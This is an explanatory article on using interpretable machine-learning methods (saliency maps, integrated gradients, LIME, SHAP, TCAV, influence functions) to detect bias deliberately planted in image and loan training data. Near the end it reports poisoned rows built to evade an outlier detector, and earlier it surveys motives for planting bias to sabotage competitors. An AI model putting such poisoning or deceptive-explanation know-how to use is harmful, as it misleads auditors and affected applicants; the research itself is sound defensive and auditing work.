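# Using interpretable machine learning to detect bias planted in training data

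## Planted bias and the methods used to look for it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers rarely write its rules by hand. Instead, they collect correctly labeled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. Nothing in this process specifies which property of the inputs the program will use. If an irrelevant detail accompanies a label throughout the examples, the classifier may learn that detail instead of what the label names. Interpretable machine learning is the study of methods that show people how a model reaches its outputs. Researchers test these methods by deliberately planting such a detail in the training data and checking whether the methods reveal it.

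Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from December 2022, compares two classifiers that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, and the other on a collection in which only the cat photographs had a watermark in the corner. On 50 test pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, the two perform about equally well. On pictures without watermarks, the classifier trained on the marked collection almost always predicts "dog" because it learned to detect watermarks.

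Accuracy on those 50 pictures could not have revealed the problem. Engineers normally set aside part of a collection for testing, and that part has the same accidental patterns as the rest, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes as frequent. The shortcut can even look like an improvement. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pictures after putting a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They measured the chance, in percent, that the network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so a score of 50 is guessing. The network scored 92 when the test pictures had the same pattern of marks, while a network trained and tested on unmarked pictures scored 90. The network with the shortcut scored only 86 on unmarked test pictures,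 and 79 when half of each species carried the mark. It did worse in the last case because the marks were still there and misled it.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts and 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. After someone removed many of the words that do not generalise, a retrained version reached 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would therefore have picked the classifier that was less accurate on the web pages.

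### Correlation, reliance and whether the reliance is wrong

A planted bias is a misleading link between a feature and the label, deliberately added to training data by an experimenter or attacker. The planted feature, such as a watermark, is a shortcut: it predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Many researchers call this a spurious correlation. Three questions about such a feature are easy to confuse: whether it correlates with the label in the data, whether the trained model relies on it, and whether that reliance is wrong.

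Anyone can measure the correlation between a feature and a label by counting examples in the training data, but measuring reliance requires testing a trained model. Reliance is the degree to which that model's output changes when someone adds, removes or alters the feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows that a strong correlation does not guarantee reliance. The study covered models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no". Neither of the two language models trained for the study, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), used that cue. BERT used three other cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not, although both had learned from the same data.

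A model does not always learn to rely on a correlation planted in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five false correlations in sound recordings, and the models learned to rely on four of them. A model may also encode a feature without using it to make predictions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites clinical work in which models encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

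Whether a model's reliance on a feature is wrong depends on what the model is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water, so the link between background and label exists in the world as well as in the data set. The background is a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird by its body, but it is the relevant feature if the task is to classify by habitat. Even an explanation method that measures reliance accurately cannot show whether that reliance is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that judging a feature spurious requires expertise in the subject.

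### Why anyone plants a bias

Experimenters plant bias so that they know what a correct explanation should show. Without that knowledge, explanations are very hard to grade. If a method highlights a patch of background in a cat picture, the method may be at fault, or the model may really be using the background. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, looked for an empirical test that could separate these cases and found none that satisfied them, so they turned to mathematical axioms. Planting bias is another solution. Once the experimenter has confirmed that a model relies on a planted watermark, an explanation that points only to the cat's ears is at least incomplete.

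*When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, suggests other reasons to plant bias. A firm could hide discriminatory lending or hiring behind a biased algorithm, or release biased data in the hope that competitors will train on it and spoil their own products. Political groups could use biased systems to exclude people, and foreign governments could use them to deepen divisions. The piece puts most weight on deniability, since so much ordinary data is already biased that an attacker can pass planted bias off as an accident. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the piece documents no actual case. Planting can also be harmless, and *Navigating Shortcuts* mentions owners who build a hidden mark into a model so that they can later prove it is theirs.

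*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that standard training minimises the average error on the training examples, regardless of which feature reduces it. If a shortcut correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the intended feature, training favours the shortcut, which is why planting a bias tends to work.

### The general procedure

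Most planting experiments follow the same course, which Adebayo and colleagues set out most explicitly. The experimenter first contaminates the data, for instance by pasting a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all prepubescent children in a dataset for estimating bone age. The share of contaminated images can vary. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a solid block of colour, one colour per class, to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images and trained a separate classifier at each rate. This allows a finer test than a yes-or-no result, because the importance that a method assigns to real content should fall as the classifier's accuracy on clean images falls. For the method proposed in that paper, the correlation between importance and accuracy was 0.85 on one image collection and 0.82 on another.

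Next the experimenter trains a model in the ordinary way on the contaminated data, and usually a comparison model that has no such shortcut. Then comes a step that careless experiments skip, which is to verify that the model took the bait. The tool for this is a counterfactual test: change one feature of an input, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues turn it into a number, the spurious score. Let $s$ be the planted signal and $j$ the class it accompanied in training. Then

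$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } s \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

The score measures how often adding the signal to an input switches the model's answer to class $j$, counting only inputs that lack the signal and that the model does not already assign to $j$. A model counts as relying on the signal if the score exceeds 0.85, and as normal if the score stays below 0.1 for every signal and class.

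*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) stamps a watermark on every training image of the handwritten digit 6 and builds two test sets. One keeps this pattern, and the other puts the watermark on 20% of images across all ten digits, so it no longer predicts the digit. The drop in accuracy from the first set to the second measures the harm from relying on the watermark.

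A phrase is harder to remove cleanly from a sentence than a tag is from an X-ray. Ravuru and Srivastava use one language model to rewrite the sentence without the cue while keeping its meaning, and a different model to check the result. They then measure the average change in the probability of the suspect label. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. Because a rewrite still alters more than the cue, they treat the measured effect as an upper bound on the cue's own contribution.

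The experimenter computes and scores explanations only at this point. These are usually post hoc explanations, meaning they are computed after training for a model that is not interpretable by design. For images, the ideal explanation is a map that marks only the planted signal, and the score is the similarity between that map and the one the method produces. The experimenter must also apply the same method to the comparison model. If the method highlights the watermark there too, that is a false alarm, because the comparison model does not use the watermark as a shortcut.

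In the cat and dog experiment of Clark and colleagues, five popular attribution methods gave the watermark high importance largely because it stood out in the picture. For the network that had learned the watermark, all five gave the marked area about twice the importance of an average part of the picture. They gave similar results for networks trained with the mark spread evenly over cats and dogs, and for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Between the first two kinds of network, whether the mark had been informative explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance scores.

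### Gradients and integrated gradients

The methods in that experiment are feature attributions, which score how much each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, contributed to one prediction. The simplest way to get these scores is to cover part of the picture with a black box and rerun the model. The watermark classifier's answer changes when the box covers the marked corner. However, covering one patch at a time is slow, and it fails when a single small box hides too little of the mark to change the answer.

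A gradient does the job for all pixels at once. For a model output $f(x)$, say the score for "cat", the attribution of feature $i$ is the derivative

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes with a tiny change in that feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such derivatives to draw a saliency map, a picture in which the bright pixels are those that affect the class score most.

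For the watermark classifier, these maps mostly highlight the corner containing the watermark. Google PAIR also tested a classifier trained with watermarks on only half of the cat pictures. It misclassified many unmarked cats as dogs, plausibly because the watermark was missing, but very few maps highlighted the empty corner. Another of Google PAIR's classifiers relied on the animal's colour. Its maps highlighted the face and body, as a person would hope, so they could have falsely reassured an inspector.

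Gradients can also be zero for an input that affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Similarly, when a network already gives a class a probability close to 1, the gradient can be close to zero even for the features that led to that prediction.

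Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

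The choice of baseline affects which features integrated gradients can detect. A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution however the model uses it, so a black mark gets zero attribution when the baseline is a black image. The axioms behind the method leave the choice of baseline open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof that integrated gradients is the unique correct method fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

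### LIME and SHAP

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no access to the model's inner workings. It replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a simple model that a person can read. For a photograph the steps are these:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random patches greyed out, and run the classifier on each.
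3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present, using only a few patches.

The weights of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of patches present in it, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The choice of patches limits what LIME can find. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no single patch is responsible, and the explanation cannot express the real reason.

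SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine revealing the features of an input one at a time and noting how much the expected prediction moves at each step. The movement depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. With $M$ features, and $v(S)$ for the expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the attribution is

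$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ whose features are independent, this collapses to

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. The starting point, to which the attributions add, is the mean prediction. (The paper prints it as $b$, which is right only when every feature averages zero.)

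A small invented example shows how these definitions behave. Suppose a model computes a cat score from two features, the pointedness of the ears on a scale from 0 to 1 and the presence of a watermark, coded 1 or 0:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.3 \cdot \text{ears} + 0.5 \cdot \text{watermark}.$$

Both features average 0.5 in the training data, so the mean score is 0.5, and the model classifies an image as a cat if its score is higher. A cat with an ear value of 0.9 scores 0.87 with a watermark and 0.37 without one, which is low enough for the model to classify it as a dog.

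| Method | Marked cat: ears | Marked cat: watermark | Unmarked cat: ears | Unmarked cat: watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.25 |

For the marked cat, all three methods rank the watermark above the ears. For the unmarked cat, SHAP correctly attributes the answer "dog" to the missing watermark, which lowered the "cat" score by 0.25, enough to change the answer. Integrated gradients assigns the watermark zero because the watermark's value equals the baseline. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because SHAP compares the picture with an average picture, while integrated gradients compares it with a blank one.

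Planting a bias makes features depend on each other, so the assumption of independent features is suspect here. If all cats carry the mark and no dogs do, an image with the mark is also more likely to show pointed ears. Suppose a second model, $0.1 + 0.8 \cdot \text{ears}$, ignores the watermark, and ears average 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for dogs. Revealing the watermark first raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.74, while revealing it after the ears changes nothing. The average over the two orders is 0.12, so SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it credits a feature that has no influence on the output. The shortcut formula for independent features gives the correct value of zero. An analyst who does not know which version the software computes may therefore mistake a correlation in the data for evidence that the model relies on a feature. Suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label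 but help a model cancel noise in another feature, can also receive credit.

### Concepts, training examples and readable models

Pixels are an awkward unit for a property such as "striped" or "female". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed testing such concepts directly, in a method called TCAV. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures, feeds both to the network, and records the activations, the numbers that one of its internal layers produces. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, is the concept activation vector. For an input $x$ with activations $a(x)$, the sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

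$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v,$$

where $h_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ as a function of those activations. It measures how the score would change if the activations moved slightly toward the concept. The TCAV score is the share of inputs of class $k$ for which $S(x)$ is positive. Any set of pictures yields some direction, even a meaningless one, so the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discards concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. Because the score counts only signs, a weak but consistent influence can score as high as a strong one.

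In an early planting experiment, the same researchers wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied how often the caption matched the picture, and trained four networks. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had depended on the words. For cabs, all four used the image more than the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this result. Fifty online workers then judged from saliency maps whether the image or the caption had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they felt very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

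Another family of methods traces a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if one training example had been absent. Retraining once for every example costs too much, so they estimate the effect of giving example $z$ slightly more weight on the loss $L$, the measure of error, at a test input:

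$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing $z$ from a set of $n$ examples changes the test loss by about $-I/n$. The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, which neural networks do not have. For a simple digit classifier, however, the estimates closely matched actual retraining. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) rescales the score so that a positive value means removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

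If the watermark classifier calls a marked dog a cat, many of the top images in such a ranking should be marked cats, but a person still has to notice what those images have in common. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to specific regions of training images, and report that this exposed planted patches that ordinary attribution missed.

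The alternative to all of these is an inherently interpretable model, whose structure shows how it reaches its output. In the two-feature cat score above, the weight of 0.5 on the watermark shows the model's reliance on it without SHAP. Short decision trees and small scoring tables can be read directly in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues object that a model with five or ten features is useless for text, and that a linear model with hundreds of active features is too large to understand by reading it. Photographs are also difficult because the raw data have no "watermark" column unless somebody creates one.

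### The husky and the wolf

Much of the hope that explanations expose shortcuts goes back to a small demonstration in the 2016 LIME paper. It used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

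They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. It had mislabeled two of the pictures, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At this point, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

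The change is large, but the experiment's design favoured the method. The students were trained to think about spurious correlations, and nearly half had guessed the answer without help. All of them answered the same questions twice, so some of the gain may come from a second look. Snow is also easy to recognise once it is highlighted. Adebayo and colleagues dispute that such success carries over to inspectors who do not know what to look for.

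## Loan decisions with discrimination written into the data

Discrimination in a table of loan applications is harder to spot than snow in a photograph, because it can be spread over several columns or lie in the recorded outcomes. Researchers who plant it usually vary one or more of label bias, proxies and under-representation. Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that affects one group more than another, as when a bank's past staff turned down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group. A proxy is a column that carries information about a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the decision should not depend. Postcode, for example, may be a proxy for ethnicity. Under-representation means the table has too few members of a group.

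### Generators of biased tables

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, built a program that invents a population and gives each kind of bias its own adjustable strength. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues set out the equations in a shorter paper of the same year, also called *Bias On Demand*. In simplified notation, let $G$ be 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. A salary $R$ and a hidden score $S$ then follow

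$$R = -\beta_1 G + \text{noise}, \qquad S = \alpha_R R - \alpha_Q Q - \beta_2 G + \text{noise},$$

and a person's true outcome is positive if $S$ exceeds a threshold. The parameter $\beta_1$ lowers the group's salaries, and $\beta_2$ lowers its outcomes directly. $Q$ is the part of the city where the person lives. People with low salaries are more likely to live in a high-numbered zone, and another parameter makes this more likely for the disadvantaged group at any salary, which turns the neighbourhood into a proxy.

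These parameters change the facts that the table describes, while others change only how the table records them. To plant label bias, the program subtracts a further amount $\beta_3 G$ from the score before it applies the threshold, so some members of the group who earned a positive outcome get a negative one in the data. It can understate their salaries in the same way. To plant under-representation, it drops members of the group and keeps mainly those with low salaries. With every bias parameter at zero, the program produces a population without planted bias for comparison. The experimenter also keeps the true outcome next to the recorded one. Nobody has the true outcome for real loans, where different biases can leave much the same pattern in the data.

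In experiments, Baumann and colleagues reduced the unfairness caused by several of these biases by adjusting a model's scores after training, often without losing accuracy. This failed when the recorded outcomes were biased. They also found that deleting the protected column can make a model less fair if another column is mismeasured. For example, if the recorded salaries of group B were 5,000 too low, a model given each person's group could learn to add the 5,000 back, but without that column it would treat B's members as poorer than they are.

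In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) generated loan data by simulating applicants one by one. Members of the privileged group A start with wealth between 50 and 89, and members of group B with wealth between 30 and 59. The chance of having a job is 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B, and the chance of owning a house is 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B. Applicants with enough trust, which is computed from education and wealth, join a network of peers who exchange money. Most who join are members of A.

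The simulation adds prejudice at the loan decision by multiplying the qualification score of group A's members by $1+\beta$ and that of group B's members by $1-\beta$. It then approves everyone above a threshold and flips 5% of the labels at random to imitate measurement error. Four values of $\beta$ (0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) and four shares of group A (50% to 80%) gave 16 scenarios. The researchers trained classifiers on the results without giving them wealth, credit score, education or trust.

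Those classifiers still favoured group A. Overall performance looked respectable in most scenarios, but accuracy and related measures were considerably lower for B than for A. Even with $\beta = 0$ and groups of equal size, the classifier missed more of the qualified applicants in B than in A. The groups differ in wealth and employment before anyone applies, so that scenario is not a bias-free control.

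A training constraint that brings the two groups' approval rates closer together gave the fairest results in all 16 scenarios for a classifier trained on the whole table at once, and in 15 of 16 for one trained on a stream of applications. A different constraint, on error rates, gave the best overall performance in 14 of the 16 whole-table scenarios but did little to improve fairness. To see what the approval-rate constraint had changed, Inácio and colleagues computed Shapley values, the game-theory quantities behind SHAP, for single features and pairs of features. After the constraint, influence had generally spread from a few dominant features, such as the applicant's loan history, to many, though one strong pair kept its influence in the most biased whole-table scenario. The plots show feature influence for one randomly chosen applicant for each type of classifier, but the researchers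 report that the patterns held in most cases.

### Why the protected column is not enough

Inácio and colleagues used explanations to describe a repair. An auditor who receives a finished model instead needs to find out whether it discriminates at all. An obvious approach is to look up the attribution of the protected column. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes this as a check of demographic parity, the condition that a model's predictions are independent of group membership. Under this check, the model violates the condition if the average size of the protected attribute's SHAP value is well above zero, and complies if it is negligible.

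A small invented example shows what this misses. A lender's model computes a score from two columns, the applicant's group and a flag for certain postcodes:

$$\text{score} = 0 \cdot \text{group} - 1 \cdot \text{flag}.$$

The flag is 1 for 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and the groups are equal in size, so the average flag is 0.5. By the SHAP formula for independent features, which multiplies the weight by the distance from the mean, the flag contributes −0.5 to the score of an applicant who has it and +0.5 to the score of one who does not. The averages for the two groups are

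$$\text{B: } 0.8 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.3, \qquad \text{A: } 0.2 \times (-0.5) + 0.8 \times 0.5 = +0.3.$$

The gap of 0.6 is the whole difference between the groups' average scores of −0.8 and −0.2. If the lender approves every applicant who doesn't have the flag, 80% of A and 20% of B get a loan. Yet the group column has an attribution of exactly zero for every applicant, so an auditor who reads only that column would pass the model. To find the problem, the auditor has to compare every column's attributions between the groups.

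The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between columns splits the gap evenly, so the group column gets an average of −0.15 for B and +0.15 for A. That would alert the auditor here, but this version can miss bias in other cases. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a model's score depends on a single feature that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The protected attribute is the square of that feature, so one group has the values ±1 and the other ±2. The feature averages zero within each group, so both versions of SHAP give the protected attribute zero attribution. Yet if the score equals the feature and a lender approves scores above 1.5, half of the ±2 group gets a loan and nobody in the ±1 group does.

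Comparing average attributions is not always enough, though it was for the postcode. In the counterexample, the feature's average attribution is zero in both groups, and only the spread differs.

Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, observed the proxy problem in a trained neural network. They generated a table in which the label was influenced by a proxy that matched the protected attribute 90% of the time, but not by the protected attribute itself. Their network multiplies each feature by a learned attention weight before combining the features, so they could switch one off by setting its weight to zero. Switching off the protected attribute barely changed the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Switching off the proxy sharply reduced the gap, but accuracy also fell sharply because the proxy was the only useful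 predictor.

In a second data set, the protected attribute was unrelated to the label and the other features, but 90% of people had the same value. The network still used the attribute, and this time switching it off made the predictions fairer. The protected attribute can therefore cause the unfairness in one data set and be nearly irrelevant to it in another.

### Predicting the group from the attributions

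Mougan and colleagues turn the comparison between groups into a statistical test. They divide the data into three parts and train the model on the first. On the second, they compute the model's Shapley values for every applicant, leave out the protected column, and train a second classifier, the inspector, to predict each applicant's group from the Shapley values alone. They then test how well the inspector does on the third.

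The measure is the AUC, the probability that the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, which the researchers call equal treatment, every inspector has an expected AUC of 0.5. A value reliably above 0.5 is therefore evidence that the model treats the groups differently. In the postcode example, an inspector that predicts "B" whenever the flag's attribution is negative would reach an AUC of 0.8.

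Equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity. A prediction is the sum of its attributions plus a constant, so if the attributions do not depend on the group, neither does the prediction. But predictions can be independent of the group even when the attributions are not. Mougan and colleagues describe a model that adds two features. In one group the first feature averages 2 and the second −2, and in the other group these averages are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but the attributions are easy to tell apart.

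Planted data gave them a way to check the test against known answers. They drew 10,000 samples with three features that the model could use. The third was correlated with a hidden variable that determined group membership, and they varied this correlation from 0 to 1. The label came from one of two rules:

| Scenario | Label depends on | Group test on attributions | Test on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
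| Indirect | all three features | AUC rises with the correlation | AUC rises with the correlation |
| Uninformative | the two features unrelated to the group | AUC stays near 0.5 | AUC rises with the correlation: false alarm |

In the uninformative scenario, the third column still reveals the group, so any test that looks only at the inputs reports unfairness. But the column doesn't help the trained model predict the outcome, and the column's attributions stay close to zero. The group test correctly reported no unfairness, because the column correlates with the group but the model doesn't rely on it. A test on the predictions alone also gave no false alarm, but it was less sensitive than the group test when the discrimination was real.

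Mougan and colleagues compared every pair of racial groups in US census data, where the task was to predict income. The inspector separated the groups better from attributions than from predictions. Its coefficients also indicate which columns drive the difference. Education contributed a lot, and weekly working hours contributed less. The test does not determine whether a lender or employer may use education.

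The test does not require a record of correct outcomes, so Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, presents it as a way to check a deployed model before anyone acts on its predictions. It does require the group membership of the people in the test data, even if the model never receives that information.

A result near 0.5 is weaker evidence than a high one, because the inspector may be too crude. The inspectors in the main experiments were logistic regressions, which give each attribution a single weight. A logistic regression would not detect the difference between the groups in the counterexample with the values ±1 and ±2, because both groups have the same average attributions, but a decision tree could separate them perfectly. Someone can also deliberately build a discriminatory model whose explanations look unbiased.

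### Tracing the bias to training rows

Attributions can show an auditor that a model relies on postcode, but not which part of the training data caused it to. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents Gopher, a system built to find that part. Gopher looks for groups of training rows that a person can describe in a few words, such as "women aged 45 or over", and whose removal would make the model fairer.

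Let $F(D)$ be the unfairness of a model trained on the rows $D$, for example the difference between two groups' approval rates on test data. The responsibility of a subset $T$ is

$$\text{responsibility}(T) = \frac{F(D) - F(D \setminus T)}{F(D)},$$

the share of the unfairness that disappears when someone deletes $T$ and retrains. Gopher divides this by the fraction of rows in $T$, so that it prefers small subsets with a large effect.

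Gopher estimates the effect with Koh and Liang's influence functions, which avoids retraining for every candidate, and adds a correction because similar rows reinforce each other. It begins with single conditions, such as "age at least 45", and discards any that cover too few rows (under 5% in the main experiments). It then combines the remaining conditions in pairs, triples and so on, keeping a combination only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of both parts. Finally, it skips descriptions that overlap heavily with ones it has already listed.

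On a data set of 1,000 German bank customers, a logistic regression favoured older people. The top subset Gopher found was women aged 45 or over. They made up 5% of the training rows, and removing them and retraining reduced the unfairness by 55.2%. The next subset, men aged 45 or over who had duly paid back all their credits, made up 6.25% of the rows and accounted for 35.8% of the unfairness. Most people in both subsets had the label "low credit risk". This shows where the model's preference came from, but it does not show that the labels are wrong, because some older customers may have been good borrowers.

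The second data set, Adult, comes from the US census and has a documented flaw in that it records household income for married people. Most of the married people in it are men, so a model learns to associate men with high incomes. Removing all married people, about 47% of the rows, eliminates almost all the bias. This group is not among Gopher's top answers because the ranking penalises large subsets. For a neural network trained on this data, the top answer was men with a bachelor's degree who worked in the private sector. They made up 7.89% of the rows, and removing them reduced the bias by only 12.0%. The influence estimates for the neural network also greatly understated the effect of removing rows.

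Gopher can also propose changing rows instead of deleting them. In data on 72,548 police stops in New York, one influential subset consisted of white people who seemed to be casing a victim but whom the police mostly did not frisk. Deleting these rows reduced the racial bias of a model that predicts frisking by 8.2%. Changing them so that the people were near the scene of an offence and no longer seemed to be casing a victim reduced it by 13.7%.

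The closest this work comes to a planting experiment is a short test in which Pradhan and colleagues inserted poisoned rows, designed to make a model unfair and to resemble ordinary rows. A standard outlier detector found none of them. When the researchers grouped all rows into clusters and ranked the clusters by estimated influence on the bias, the top two contained almost 70% of the poisoned rows. An analyst would still have to separate these from any clean rows in the same clusters, and the researchers leave a detailed study to future work.

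### Which planted bias does the most damage

A bank worried about discrimination could collect more data on minorities, correct its labels or remove proxies. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the problems these remedies address, using seven existing data sets, five of tables and two of medical images. To plant under-representation, they removed 20% to 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To plant label bias, they changed 20% to 100% of that group's positive labels to negative. They measured the strength of proxies by the AUC of a separate classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from the other features. The models being compared never received the protected attribute.

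The test data kept their original labels and mix of groups, so they did not contain the planted errors. The outcome measure was the difference between the two groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model identified. The table gives averages over ten training runs, using logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

| Task and protected attribute | No added bias | Group absent from training | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength (AUC) |
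|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Local violent crime, by ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Reoffending, by ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk, by age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
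| Chest disease, by sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin disease, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole disadvantaged group from the training data widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in two of the eight cases, while flipping all of the group's positive labels did so in six. For income by sex, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap as much as leaving women out of the data.

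Flipped labels made no significant difference in only two cases, reoffending and employment, and these have the weakest proxies. A model with strong proxies can identify members of the disadvantaged group and learns to apply the false negative labels to that group alone. With weak proxies it cannot separate the groups well, so in the employment data it identified fewer positive cases in both groups, and the gap between them stayed small. Ceccon and colleagues checked this by deleting the columns most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, one after another, and found that flipped labels widened the gap less as the proxies grew weaker. Flipped labels are therefore most harmful when combined with strong proxies, as in the postcode example, where the protected column itself reveals nothing.

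Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that, when labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. Their evidence is weak. With 20% of positive labels flipped, exclusion narrowed the average gap in six of eight cases, but the improvement was larger than its standard deviation across runs only for marital status (0.13 against 0.06).

The finding on under-representation is also limited in scope, because the experiment removed members of the group at random. Baumann and colleagues note that this kind of shortage cannot create disparities by itself, though it can worsen existing ones. A shortage that leaves only a group's poorest members in the data can create them on its own. Ceccon and colleagues did not test that second kind, and they warn explicitly against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise reserving scarce, carefully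 labeled data on disadvantaged groups for testing models, where a shortage would hide disparities.

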